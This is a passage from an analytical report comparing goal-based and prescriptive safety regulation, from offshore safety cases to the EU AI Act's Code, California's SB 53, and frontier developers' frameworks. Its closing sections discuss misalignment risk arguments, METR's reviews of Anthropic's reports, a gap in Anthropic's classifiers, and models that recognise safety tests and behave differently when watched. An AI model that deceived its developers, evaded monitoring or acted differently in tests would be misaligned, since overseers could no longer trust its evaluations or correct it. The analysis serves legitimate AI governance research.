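Britain's offshore safety case regime clearly had the first two effects. According to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, the Health and Safety Executive had accepted 225 safety cases for existing installations by 30 November 1995 and refused none. However, it accepted many of them only after the companies had committed to major improvement programmes.

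The Health and Safety Executive estimated that compliance had cost the industry £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, including work on the installations as well as documents. Many managers complained of bureaucracy, and one objected to writing separate safety cases for installations of identical design. Nine of the 21 companies in the Executive's survey said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems. Ten of the other twelve named Lord Cullen's report as the main influence.

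It is much harder to show that the regime reduced injuries. In its 1995 evaluation, the Executive estimated that the regime had cut the average risk to an individual worker by about 70%, but it based this estimate on a sample of figures that the companies had calculated themselves. Companies had also made many engineering changes soon after Piper Alpha, some in response to 1989 regulations that required emergency shutdown valves on pipelines. That requirement was prescriptive, so any fall in risk after the disaster was not due to safety cases alone.

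The most detailed later analysis is *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?* by Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp. They counted oil and gas leaks in British waters from 1995 to 2011, because a leak can lead to a fire or explosion, as it did on Piper Alpha. After allowing for each installation's type, age, location and water depth, they found that leaks per installation fell by 3.2% a year, or about 40% over the whole period. They attribute the fall to the commitment of companies and the regulator to the principles of the safety case regime.

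The data do not support such a firm conclusion. They begin after the regulations came into force, so they cannot show whether leaks were already falling under the old rules, and the researchers did not compare them with data from a country that kept such rules. When the researchers added the price of oil to the same model, the estimated fall shrank to 0.8% a year and was no longer statistically significant. In a second model, which allows for more random variation, the estimated fall was about 5% a year with the oil price included, but this was also not significant.

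The timing also makes it harder to credit safety cases with the fall in leaks. Safety cases became compulsory for every installation in 1995, but in the year-by-year estimates, leaks stayed within 8% of their 1995 level until 2004, then dropped to about 40% below it by 2008. (The estimate for 2011 is nearly five times the 1995 level, which looks more like a problem with the data than a real change.) On the twentieth anniversary of Piper Alpha, Judith Hackitt, who chaired the Executive, was still complaining of a "failure to reduce the number of hydrocarbon releases" and of more major injuries, the news site edie reported.

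Official reviews have not supplied the missing evidence. The UK government (2020) reviewed whether the 2015 version of the regulations was still fit for purpose. The regulations' main objective was to implement a European directive with as little burden as possible while keeping existing levels of protection. Even fully meeting that objective would not show that safety cases prevent more accidents than the rules they replaced.

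DNV GL, which sells risk management services, reported in the trade magazine E&P that European and American databases showed a steady frequency of major accidents. The company was arguing for a new approach to managing risk. Offshore death rates in different countries showed no common trend between 2008 and 2012, but five years is too short to reveal much about rare disasters.

### Rules that make companies plan

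The Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a report for the US National Academies, compared ways of regulating pipelines and offshore oil. Its expert committee found that claims for each type of regulation were too often anecdotal. Decker had similarly found little systematic empirical work on the two approaches.

The committee classed safety case regimes as "management-based" regulation. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, define this as regulation that directs organisations to plan how they will achieve a public goal but lets them choose the means. Many such rules require a plan but do not make the company convince a regulator that the plan is good enough. Studies of these rules are therefore only indirect evidence about goal-based standards.

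The committee found only a few estimates of what these rules achieve. Norway's offshore regulator combines reports of gas leaks, fires and losses of well control into an index of major accident risk, which fell by about 50% in a decade. The regulator had made management planning central to its regime well before that decade began, and the committee could not tell how much of the fall, if any, was due to that change. In the United States, Coglianese and Lazer reported that insurance claims for damage fell by 40% in roughly ten years after a rule on accidents at major chemical facilities. They warned against assuming that the rule caused the drop.

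Only one study had a design that could support a causal claim. In 2007 Lori Bennear compared more than 30,000 American factories, including some in the 14 states that had required factories to plan how to prevent toxic pollution. After controlling for other differences, she estimated that factories in those states had cut their toxic emissions by about 30% relative to factories elsewhere. This is much stronger evidence than a downward trend alone, because anything that affected factories nationwide should have shown up in both groups.

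But the study measured pollution, which factories emit all the time and can reduce steadily, not explosions or injuries. The improvement also faded, and after six years it was no longer statistically significant. The factories may have made the easy changes first, or their planning may have become a paperwork exercise, which people in the offshore industry call "pencil-whipping". The committee also cites research on small chemical firms, some of which stored chemicals off-site to stay below the threshold for regulation. Some of those chemicals were kept in unsafe conditions, so the rule had increased the risk.

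The evidence from Australian railways is less favourable. Gunningham (2004), in *Best Practice Rail Safety Regulation*, cites a government report from the state of Victoria that found no sustained improvement in rail incidents under a regime based on safety management systems. Operators did not have to show that their systems could control the risks they had identified, and the systems did not have to meet any standard of quality. Gunningham still favoured such systems, together with safety cases, for large operators, but warned that a token effort could be useless or even counterproductive. The Victorian result may therefore have more to do with operators not being required to make a safety argument than with safety arguments being ineffective.

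In *Management-Based Regulation*, a later chapter on the same approach, Coglianese and Starobin (2020) use the available research to discuss when it is likely to work. A capable regulator is probably one of the conditions. The Board's committee noted that Britain and Norway had replaced "checklist" inspectors with engineers who could judge a company's plans, and it doubted that such rules would work well without people who could do this.

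### Prescriptive rules backed by penalties

Some prescriptive rules reduce injuries. Hopkins (2005), in *New Strategies for Safety Regulators*, notes that police campaigns against speeding and drunk driving significantly reduce road deaths. He also reports good evidence that accident rates fell in American workplaces after 1971, when inspectors began to penalise every violation they found. Prescriptive rules were relatively ineffective at securing compliance where inspectors relied mainly on persuasion.

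The penalties may therefore matter as much as the kind of rule, so comparing a strictly enforced prescriptive standard with a loosely enforced goal-based one would be unfair. These successes also involve common accidents with well-understood causes. Drunk drivers are known to crash more often, but no one has comparable knowledge about a particular way of choosing training images. Graydon and Holloway found that definitive evidence was rarely available for any technique required by software standards. Experts disagree even about the value of modified condition/decision coverage.

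| Effect | Goal-based rules | Prescriptive rules |
|---|---|---|
| More paperwork | Shown offshore, although many English health organisations did not produce the documents | Likely where a standard requires records of each step, less so for a rule about a physical guard |
| Changed designs | Shown offshore, where companies promised improvements to get their safety cases accepted | Shown for specific equipment, such as shutdown valves |
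| Fewer injuries | Not shown | Shown for some road and workplace rules with penalties, but not for software standards |

Researchers have mostly studied prescriptive rules in fields where accidents are frequent enough to count, and safety cases in fields where accidents are rare. The gap in the bottom row therefore does not mean that prescriptive standards are better for machine learning.

### A study that could compare them

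Researchers could compare the two kinds of standard by introducing them at different companies on different dates. Warehouse robots that use learned components to detect people would be a good subject, because minor incidents are common enough to measure.

Suppose 60 companies agree to take part. The researchers randomly assign half to a prescriptive standard, which might require certain tests, a minimum amount of data for each lighting condition and an independent emergency stop. The other half must produce a safety case. Each company starts on a randomly assigned date within a two-year period and follows the existing rules until then.

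They can then compare each company that has switched with those still waiting. If incidents fall from 10 to 6 per 100,000 operating hours at companies writing safety cases, and from 10 to 8 at companies still waiting, the estimated effect is a 25% reduction, from 8 to 6. The waiting companies show how far incidents would have fallen anyway, for example because the models improved. Random assignment keeps careful developers from biasing the comparison, since they are equally likely to end up in either group.

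Researchers should measure incidents the same way at sites under both kinds of standard, using a definition that comes from neither. They might count every contact between a robot and a person, and every time a robot moving faster than walking pace comes within half a metre of someone. Identical recorders at every site should collect the data, because if companies reported their own incidents, a standard that encouraged honest reporting would look more dangerous.

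The number of incidents determines how long the study must run. Let *R* be the incident rate under one standard divided by the rate under the other, and let *a* and *b* be the numbers of incidents in the two groups. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the study needs approximately:

1/*a* + 1/*b* = (ln *R*)² / 7.85

If one standard leads to 30% fewer incidents than the other, *R* is 0.7, and the study needs about 150 incidents in one group and 105 in the other. At one incident per 10,000 hours, this takes about 1.5 million operating hours in each group. A group of 500 robots that each run for 3,000 hours a year would reach that total in one year.

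In practice the study would take longer, because incidents tend to cluster at certain sites. The North Sea leaks varied nearly four times as much as this simple calculation assumes. With that much variation, the study would need about 1,000 incidents and four years, and somewhat more to allow for the time companies spend waiting. Counting only deaths would be impractical, because at one death per 100 million hours, even the simple version would take 10,000 years.

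To tell the three effects apart, the researchers would also need to record:

- the hours each robot works, and under what conditions
- the date of every software update and retraining
- the staff time spent on documents
- each design change, and whether the standard prompted it
- the techniques each company used, since two safety cases under one standard may have little in common
- who assessed each company, and what penalties it faced

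Companies may be reluctant to share this information in case competitors or lawyers use it. Graydon and Holloway suggest that a trusted broker could collect the data, remove the names and pass the rest to researchers. The two groups should also have equal budgets for assessment. Equal hours might be unfair to the goal-based standard, which needs more expert and therefore more expensive assessors.

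Governments seldom assign rules at random, so a natural comparison may be more realistic than an experiment. Countries will put the UN's rules for automated driving into effect at different times, and China plans to add more detailed requirements of its own. Researchers could compare crash rates before and after each country's change, but roads, vehicles and crash reporting also differ between countries. Researchers would also need several years of consistent data from before the change, and few countries have had enough automated cars on the road to provide that data.

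A smaller experiment could produce results sooner. Researchers could give professional teams the same robot with known hazards planted in its design and training data, ask half the teams to follow a goal-based standard and half a prescriptive one, and count the hazards each team finds. Graydon and Holloway warn that professionals are hard to recruit for such work and that few would volunteer enough time to write a full safety argument. The experiment would also test only whether a standard helps people find hazards, and a company would still have to fix those hazards to make anyone safer.

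## Are the rules for frontier AI goal-based or prescriptive?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A safety case is hard to write for these models because it covers a stated use in a stated environment. People use the same model to write software, plan holidays and study viruses, and its developer cannot list every use in advance. The harms that most worry lawmakers, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help, are also too rare for anyone to measure how often a model contributes to them.

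Lawmakers identify frontier models partly by how much computation went into training them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to things like public health or security, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's threshold is 10^26. Fixed numbers like these can go out of date quickly. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for such models, assumes that the Act's duties on systemic risk will apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, but warns that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

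### Four duties with few details

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act gives providers of these models four duties. They must evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep the model and its hardware adequately secure.

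The duties to evaluate and report prescribe a process. The duties on risk and security set goals, but the article does not specify how low the risk must be or what level of security is adequate. It also does not require most providers to argue that they have met these goals.

A provider can use the code of practice to demonstrate compliance until these models have a harmonised standard, which is a European standard written at the Commission's request. A provider that follows neither must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". SW01 gave providers a similar choice.

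The Code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission's powers to demand information, access models or order recalls took effect on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

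### What a provider has to justify

The Code's safety chapter gives the argument that Article 55 leaves out. A provider that signs the chapter must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other systemic risks that its model might create.

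For each of the four risks, the provider defines measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. Suppose a provider's tiers for cyberattacks depend on the share of test networks a model can break into unaided, and the next tier starts at 50%. The provider must describe the safeguards it would need at that tier and justify why using the tiers this way keeps the risk acceptable.

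The provider must also leave a safety margin, because testers may not discover everything a model can do and attackers may bypass its safeguards. In the example, the provider might apply the stricter safeguards once the model breaks into 30% of the networks. The Code does not set the size of the margin, so the provider has to justify choosing 30% rather than 40%.

If the provider finds the risk unacceptable, it must not proceed until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment. Before release, it writes a Model Report with a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable. The report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold, so the provider must record some defeaters in advance. For example, customers might connect the model to tools it did not have during testing. If that happens, the provider must update the report.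 Even without such a change, it must generally update the reports on its most capable models every six months.

This is close to a safety case, though it isn't called one. As with UL 4600, its weakness is that the developer decides what "acceptable" means. Two providers could test equally dangerous models, choose different limits and both follow the Code.

Nobody outside the provider has to accept the argument before release, either. The provider gives the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, it can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as an interim version contains the justification. By contrast, nobody could run an offshore oil platform until the regulator had accepted its safety case.

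The Code requires independent outsiders to test most new models, but testing a model is different from judging whether the whole argument holds. A provider that looks early for qualified testers and finds none may go ahead without them, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Much therefore depends on the AI Office's staff. A Model Report is probably harder to judge than a safety case for an infusion pump. The drafters praised the staff's skill but wanted the safety unit to grow to 100 people, and warned that nobody there had the job of following frontier developments.

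### Where the Code fixes the technique

The chapter is far more prescriptive about protecting a model from theft. A provider sets a security goal, which must cover at least an attack by about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. An appendix lists measures such as multi-factor authentication, encryption with at least 256-bit security, background checks on staff and a register of every device that stores the model's parameters.

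A provider may replace most of the listed measures with alternatives that achieve the same objective, but must explain in the Model Report why the alternatives achieve it. For example, a company with no register of devices would have to show that it could still account for every copy of its model. The railway regulation treats departures from a code of practice similarly.

The rules for safety measures inside the model are much looser. These measures must be "appropriate" and robust against people who try to defeat them. The chapter lists eight examples, including filtering the training data and training the model to refuse dangerous requests, but requires none of them.

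| Subject | What the chapter mainly fixes | What the provider can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | An argument | The limits and the safety margin |
| Model evaluation | A process, with state-of-the-art methods | The particular tests |
| Safety measures in the model | A goal | Any appropriate measures |
| Protection against theft | Techniques | Alternatives that achieve the same objectives |
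| Incident reports | Contents and deadlines | Very little |

Security and safety measures probably differ because security techniques are more mature. Security engineers have long experience with encryption and can test whether a company has applied it properly. Nobody has comparable grounds for saying that a certain amount of refusal training makes a model safe enough to release.

For model evaluation, the Code falls between goal-based and prescriptive rules by requiring methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". It defines this as the forefront of research and practice, beyond the best practice that providers already accept. The requirement can become stricter without a new edition of the Code, which avoids the delays that Robens's committee found in British factory law. But an assessor has to work out what the state of the art is at any given time, and the best available test may still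 be poor. The duty to justify the remaining risk therefore matters, because even a provider that uses the best test has to explain what that test could have missed.

### Models that are "similarly safe"

A provider can skip some of this work if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already dealt with. Suppose a company releases a cheaper version of an existing model. The new version qualifies for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

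- The provider foresees no materially different way in which it could cause that harm.
- It scores no higher than the old model on tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from negligible or harmless increases.
- The provider knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

The company then does not need outside evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates. This is the same idea as the FDA's predicate device and the railways' reference system. It avoids repeating an argument for a minor variant.

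The reference model is the weak point. It can be a model whose risks the provider has assessed under the Code. It can also be any model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, provided that the provider knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. In the second case, a new model could qualify by comparison with one that never went through the full process.

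Small increases in risk could also add up. The FDA compares each retrained medical model with the original device, but the Code has no such rule. A provider could assess one model, treat a slightly more capable one as similar, and later use the second as the reference for a third. Each step would have to not materially increase risk, which is hard to judge when the steps are small.

### High-risk systems and the presumption of conformity

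The AI Act takes a different approach to high-risk AI systems, such as those that help run critical infrastructure, choose job applicants or assist the police. Its requirements for these systems are deliberately abstract. Technical standards are meant to make these requirements "more prescriptive" (*Making digital regulation work*, 2025).

Under *Article 40* of the Act, a system is presumed to meet a requirement if it conforms to a harmonised standard that covers the requirement and is listed in the EU's Official Journal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who must show that the system does not comply. *Article 41* gives the same effect to "common specifications", which the Commission can adopt itself.

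The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law, confirms that codes of practice have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. A frontier developer that follows the code of practice has a recognised way to show compliance, but the authorities do not have to presume that it complies.

The deadline for the standards on high-risk systems slipped from April 2025 to August 2026, according to slides from the Council of the European Union. To save time, the standards bodies decided in 2025 that they could publish a draft without a final vote if the public consultation on it went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this measure exceptional and temporary. Any comments from the consultation would have to wait for the next version, so companies could be following a standard with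 known faults.

The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026 and covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official quality website, listed the standard on risk management as still in development.

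The EU also postponed the law's duties for high-risk systems, and lawmakers gave the late standards as one of the main reasons. The duties were due to start in August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

EN 18286 is mostly a process standard, and the presumption of conformity extends only to the duties the standard covers. A company that follows it should have good records and clear responsibilities, but could still build a recruitment system that makes bad decisions.

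Article 40 also applies to general-purpose models, so a future harmonised standard could give frontier developers the same presumption of conformity. Little would change if the standard required a written argument. But if it listed particular tests and safeguards, a developer could gain the presumption by using techniques that nobody has shown to be sufficient, and the authorities would then have to prove that the developer had not met its duties.

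### What three American states require

California's *SB 53* (2025) requires developers to publish more but argue less. A developer of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects its models from theft and manages risks from using them internally.

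These subjects work like the prompts in UL 4600, because a developer has to cover each one but can choose its own answer. Unlike UL 4600, the law does not require the answers to form an argument that the model is acceptably safe. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. But it does not require the developer to keep this risk below a set level.

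Other parts of the law are fixed rules. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. With each new model, it must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk.

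New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also requires annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the audit requirement as the first in any state.

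Deadlines work well as fixed rules because officials can easily check whether they were met, and no one has to know how to make a model safe. The EU's Code sets reporting deadlines by type of harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

But someone still has to decide whether an incident must be reported. In California, for example, developers must report when a model deceives them to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. Two engineers could read the same logs and disagree about whether the 15-day reporting period has begun.

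### Is following one's own framework a safety goal?

Suppose one company promises in its framework not to release a model with dangerous capabilities in biology until outside experts agree that the safeguards work, and another promises to "consider appropriate safeguards". If both release the same model with the same untested safeguards, the first company breaks California law, but the second may well have complied with it.

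A duty to follow one's own framework is therefore not a safety goal in the sense used for SW01 or the offshore regulations, where the rule itself set the goal. It is closer to the management-based regulation that Coglianese and Lazer describe, since the developer effectively writes its own rule and can make it as prescriptive or vague as it likes.

Under the State of California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the penalty may matter less than the embarrassment. Both give companies a reason to make vague promises, because a company that makes no firm promises has little risk of violating its framework.

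Publication creates pressure in the other direction, because customers, journalists and rival companies can compare frameworks, and a company that weakens its own must publish its reasons. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. These rules help outsiders notice a poor framework, but they do not let the state reject one for being poor.

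The Illinois audits could help, depending on what auditors examine. If auditors check only whether a company followed its framework, they will catch broken promises but won't notice if the promises were too weak. To notice that, they would also have to judge whether the framework was good enough, using a safety standard from outside it.

Like the state laws, the EU's Code requires the provider to write a framework, but it also requires the provider to justify why following the framework keeps the risks acceptable, and not to proceed if the risks are unacceptable. This goal is loosely defined, but it is separate from the company's own promises.

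### What the companies have promised

Companies published frameworks before any law required them. The findings in SB 53 describe this as established practice among the major developers, but add that their reporting is not always consistent or sufficient. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collects passages from companies' public documents that are relevant to each safety and security measure in a draft of the Code. Such a passage shows that a company has addressed a subject, but it is weaker evidence than a record of what the company did.

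The frameworks of the three leading developers all set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and link them to safeguards, but they differ in how firmly they commit each company.

| Framework | Thresholds | Safeguards | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) | Capabilities such as helping to make chemical or biological weapons, and automating AI research | The company's own plans, listed separately from what it recommends for the whole industry | Company leaders, with outside review in some cases |
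| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Enough to sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, before release at High and also during development at Critical | An internal advisory group recommends and company leaders decide |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) | "Critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment | Recommended security levels, and a safety case before release | Internal governance bodies |

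Most of the thresholds are less fixed than they look because they describe a capability in words, such as giving a novice meaningful help to make a known biological weapon. In all three frameworks, the company decides which test results amount to "meaningful help" and whether its safeguards are good enough.

Some of the firmest promises have become looser. In 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. The February 2026 version of its policy replaced this with a much more conditional commitment to delay. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

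Under OpenAI's first framework, also from 2023, the company would release a model only if its risk score after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The 2025 version instead has company leaders judge whether the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. It also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, subject to conditions that include announcing the change publicly.

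Other changes have added duties, mostly to write and review arguments. In 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety case reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models. Anthropic's 2026 version requires regular public reports on risk. OpenAI's 2025 framework does not require safety cases, but the company announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced them.

These changes have moved the frameworks from fixed commitments towards goals. There is a reasonable case for this, because a threshold written in 2023 may not suit a model built in 2026. But it is easy to tell when a company has broken a promise to pause, while a prosecutor would struggle to prove that its leaders were wrong to call a safeguard sufficient. Under SB 53, a company that replaces a fixed commitment with a goal must publish its reasons but does not need permission.

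## How well have frontier developers' safety arguments stood up to review?

Outsiders can test a company's judgement that a safeguard is sufficient only if the company writes down its reasons and lets somebody check them. Anthropic has done this several times since October 2025 for the risk that its models might act against the company's intentions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed the arguments and mostly agreed that the risk was low, but it has often found that Anthropic's reasons did not fully support that conclusion.

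### Three ways to argue that a model is safe enough

Clymer and colleagues (2024) set out four forms of safety argument. A developer can argue that its model is not capable of a harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model does not tend towards it. It can also rely on advice from AI systems people already trust. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, have since built outline safety cases on that work, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

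| Argument | Evidence it needs | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability: the model cannot do it | Tests in which skilled people try hard to bring out the ability | The tests understate the ability, or the next model has it |
| Safeguards: something would stop it | Determined attempts to defeat the safeguards, and records showing that they cover every use | A gap in coverage, or an attack nobody tried |
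| Propensity: the model does not tend towards it | Tests of behaviour, study of the training process and records of real use | The model behaves differently outside tests |

The simplest safety argument to check is that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A model that cannot break into a small, poorly defended test network is very unlikely to break into a power company, however badly its filters work. But a model that does break into the test network may or may not be able to break into a power company, so the developer needs a harder test, and eventually it may run out of them. The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research had "saturated", meaning that the models scored too well for the tests to show the limits of their abilities.

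An inability argument also expires as models improve. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic's models are gaining ability on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. If a model was a year away from a dangerous ability at the old rate, it would be six months away at the new one. METR considers its estimate very uncertain and would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, which would put the ability about nine months or four months away.

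A developer whose model has the dangerous ability must rely on the other two arguments. For safeguards, good test scores are only part of the evidence, because a classifier (a program that screens for dangerous requests) that blocks nearly every attack in a test offers no protection where it isn't running. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had failed to notice a gap in its classifiers. As a result, it revised its past risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons for the worse, ai.rud.is reports.

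Propensity is the hardest of the three to establish. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developer did not intend, and the developer has to infer the model's aims from its behaviour and from limited methods of inspecting its internal activity. Thousands of well-behaved test runs are good evidence about situations that resemble the tests.

### Anthropic's claims about misalignment

In a first attempt, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the company's models of summer 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". The argument for that rating in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) consists of eight claims:

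1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing.
2. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is low.
3. Severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic does not know about is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
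6. They are somewhat likely to prevent one from unknown pervasive misalignment.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which harm could come about.
8. The risk that somebody has deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

The list combines all three forms of argument, starting with inability, then propensity, then safeguards. The claim about having considered enough kinds of harm serves the same purpose as the confidence case that the FDA recommends for infusion pumps.

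Anthropic supports its claim that hidden, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" with four more modest claims. Experience with its earlier models and an assessment of these particular models' alignment each suggest that such misalignment is unlikely. Experiments with training designed to be adversarial and a review of how the company trained these particular models each suggest that it is somewhat unlikely.

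Several modest arguments can together support a strong conclusion if they would fail for different reasons. But if misaligned models tend to behave well whenever they might be in a test, the record of earlier models and the latest assessment could both mislead Anthropic in the same way. The robotaxi's two sensors had the same problem, because heavy rain could impair both.

The claims about safeguards are more cautious. If "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance of preventing a catastrophe, safeguards would remove a little over half of the risk from hidden, pervasive misalignment. For this kind of misalignment, the argument depends mostly on the models being well aligned or incapable of serious covert harm.

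### What METR made of them

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on the safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the assessment methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

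METR's agreement therefore depends largely on the inability argument, and its doubts concern propensity and safeguards. Because the agreement depends on what the July models could not do, it may not apply to their successors. If Anthropic had shown that its models were well aligned and its safeguards strong, it could reuse some of that argument for a more capable model.

METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested, because it had read the internal version, which contains examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since a list of monitoring failures could help someone exploit those weaknesses. But without the examples, a careful reader of the public version would have been too confident in the safeguards.

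Jurkovic and colleagues call the review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal report, so they could spot faulty inferences but would have struggled to detect a badly run test. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it, but made no redactions. METR changed none of its conclusions after receiving the company's comments.

METR's other reviews in 2026 followed a similar pattern. In March, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Two further reviews dealt with the risk that models will automate research and development, perhaps so quickly that people lose control of the results. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, 2026) covered the February report, and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) covered the August one.

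| Subject | Anthropic's rating | METR's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low | Agreed with the rating but found several supporting claims weak |
| Automated research, February report | Very low | The report did not adequately support the rating |
| Misalignment, August report | Low | Best guess was to agree, mainly because capabilities were limited |
| Automated research, August report | Low | Agreed, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

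A rating can be correct even if the argument for it is poor. But if a reviewer has to supply different reasons, they are no longer relying on the developer's safety argument, and readers who trust the rating are mostly trusting the reviewer. The last row also shows why thresholds need an outside check. The two organisations agreed about the level of danger but disagreed about whether the threshold had been crossed, and crossing it has consequences under Anthropic's own framework.

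METR had much better access for its second look at automated research. Bot Mutiny reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are but cannot tell whether they would have drawn the same conclusions. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

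### Models that recognise tests

In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that "evaluation awareness", a model's recognition that it may be in a test, could be more common than the company believes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that, in tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. OpenAI has noticed the same tendency in its newer models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

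Test results are weaker evidence of safety if a model can recognise the test, because a test is useful only if behaviour in it resembles behaviour elsewhere. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them, so the results were accurate but were a poor guide to emissions on the road. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but a model could learn to do something similar in training without anyone intending it.

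If a model can recognise safety tests, passing them can be much weaker evidence that it is safe. Suppose that, before testing, a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is severely misaligned. Its tests would catch a misaligned model 80% of the time and would never fail a sound one. If the model passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to 0.02/0.92, or about 2%. If a misaligned model would usually recognise the tests and behave well, so that they would catch it only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to 0.08/0.98, or about 8%, although the developer's test report would look the same.

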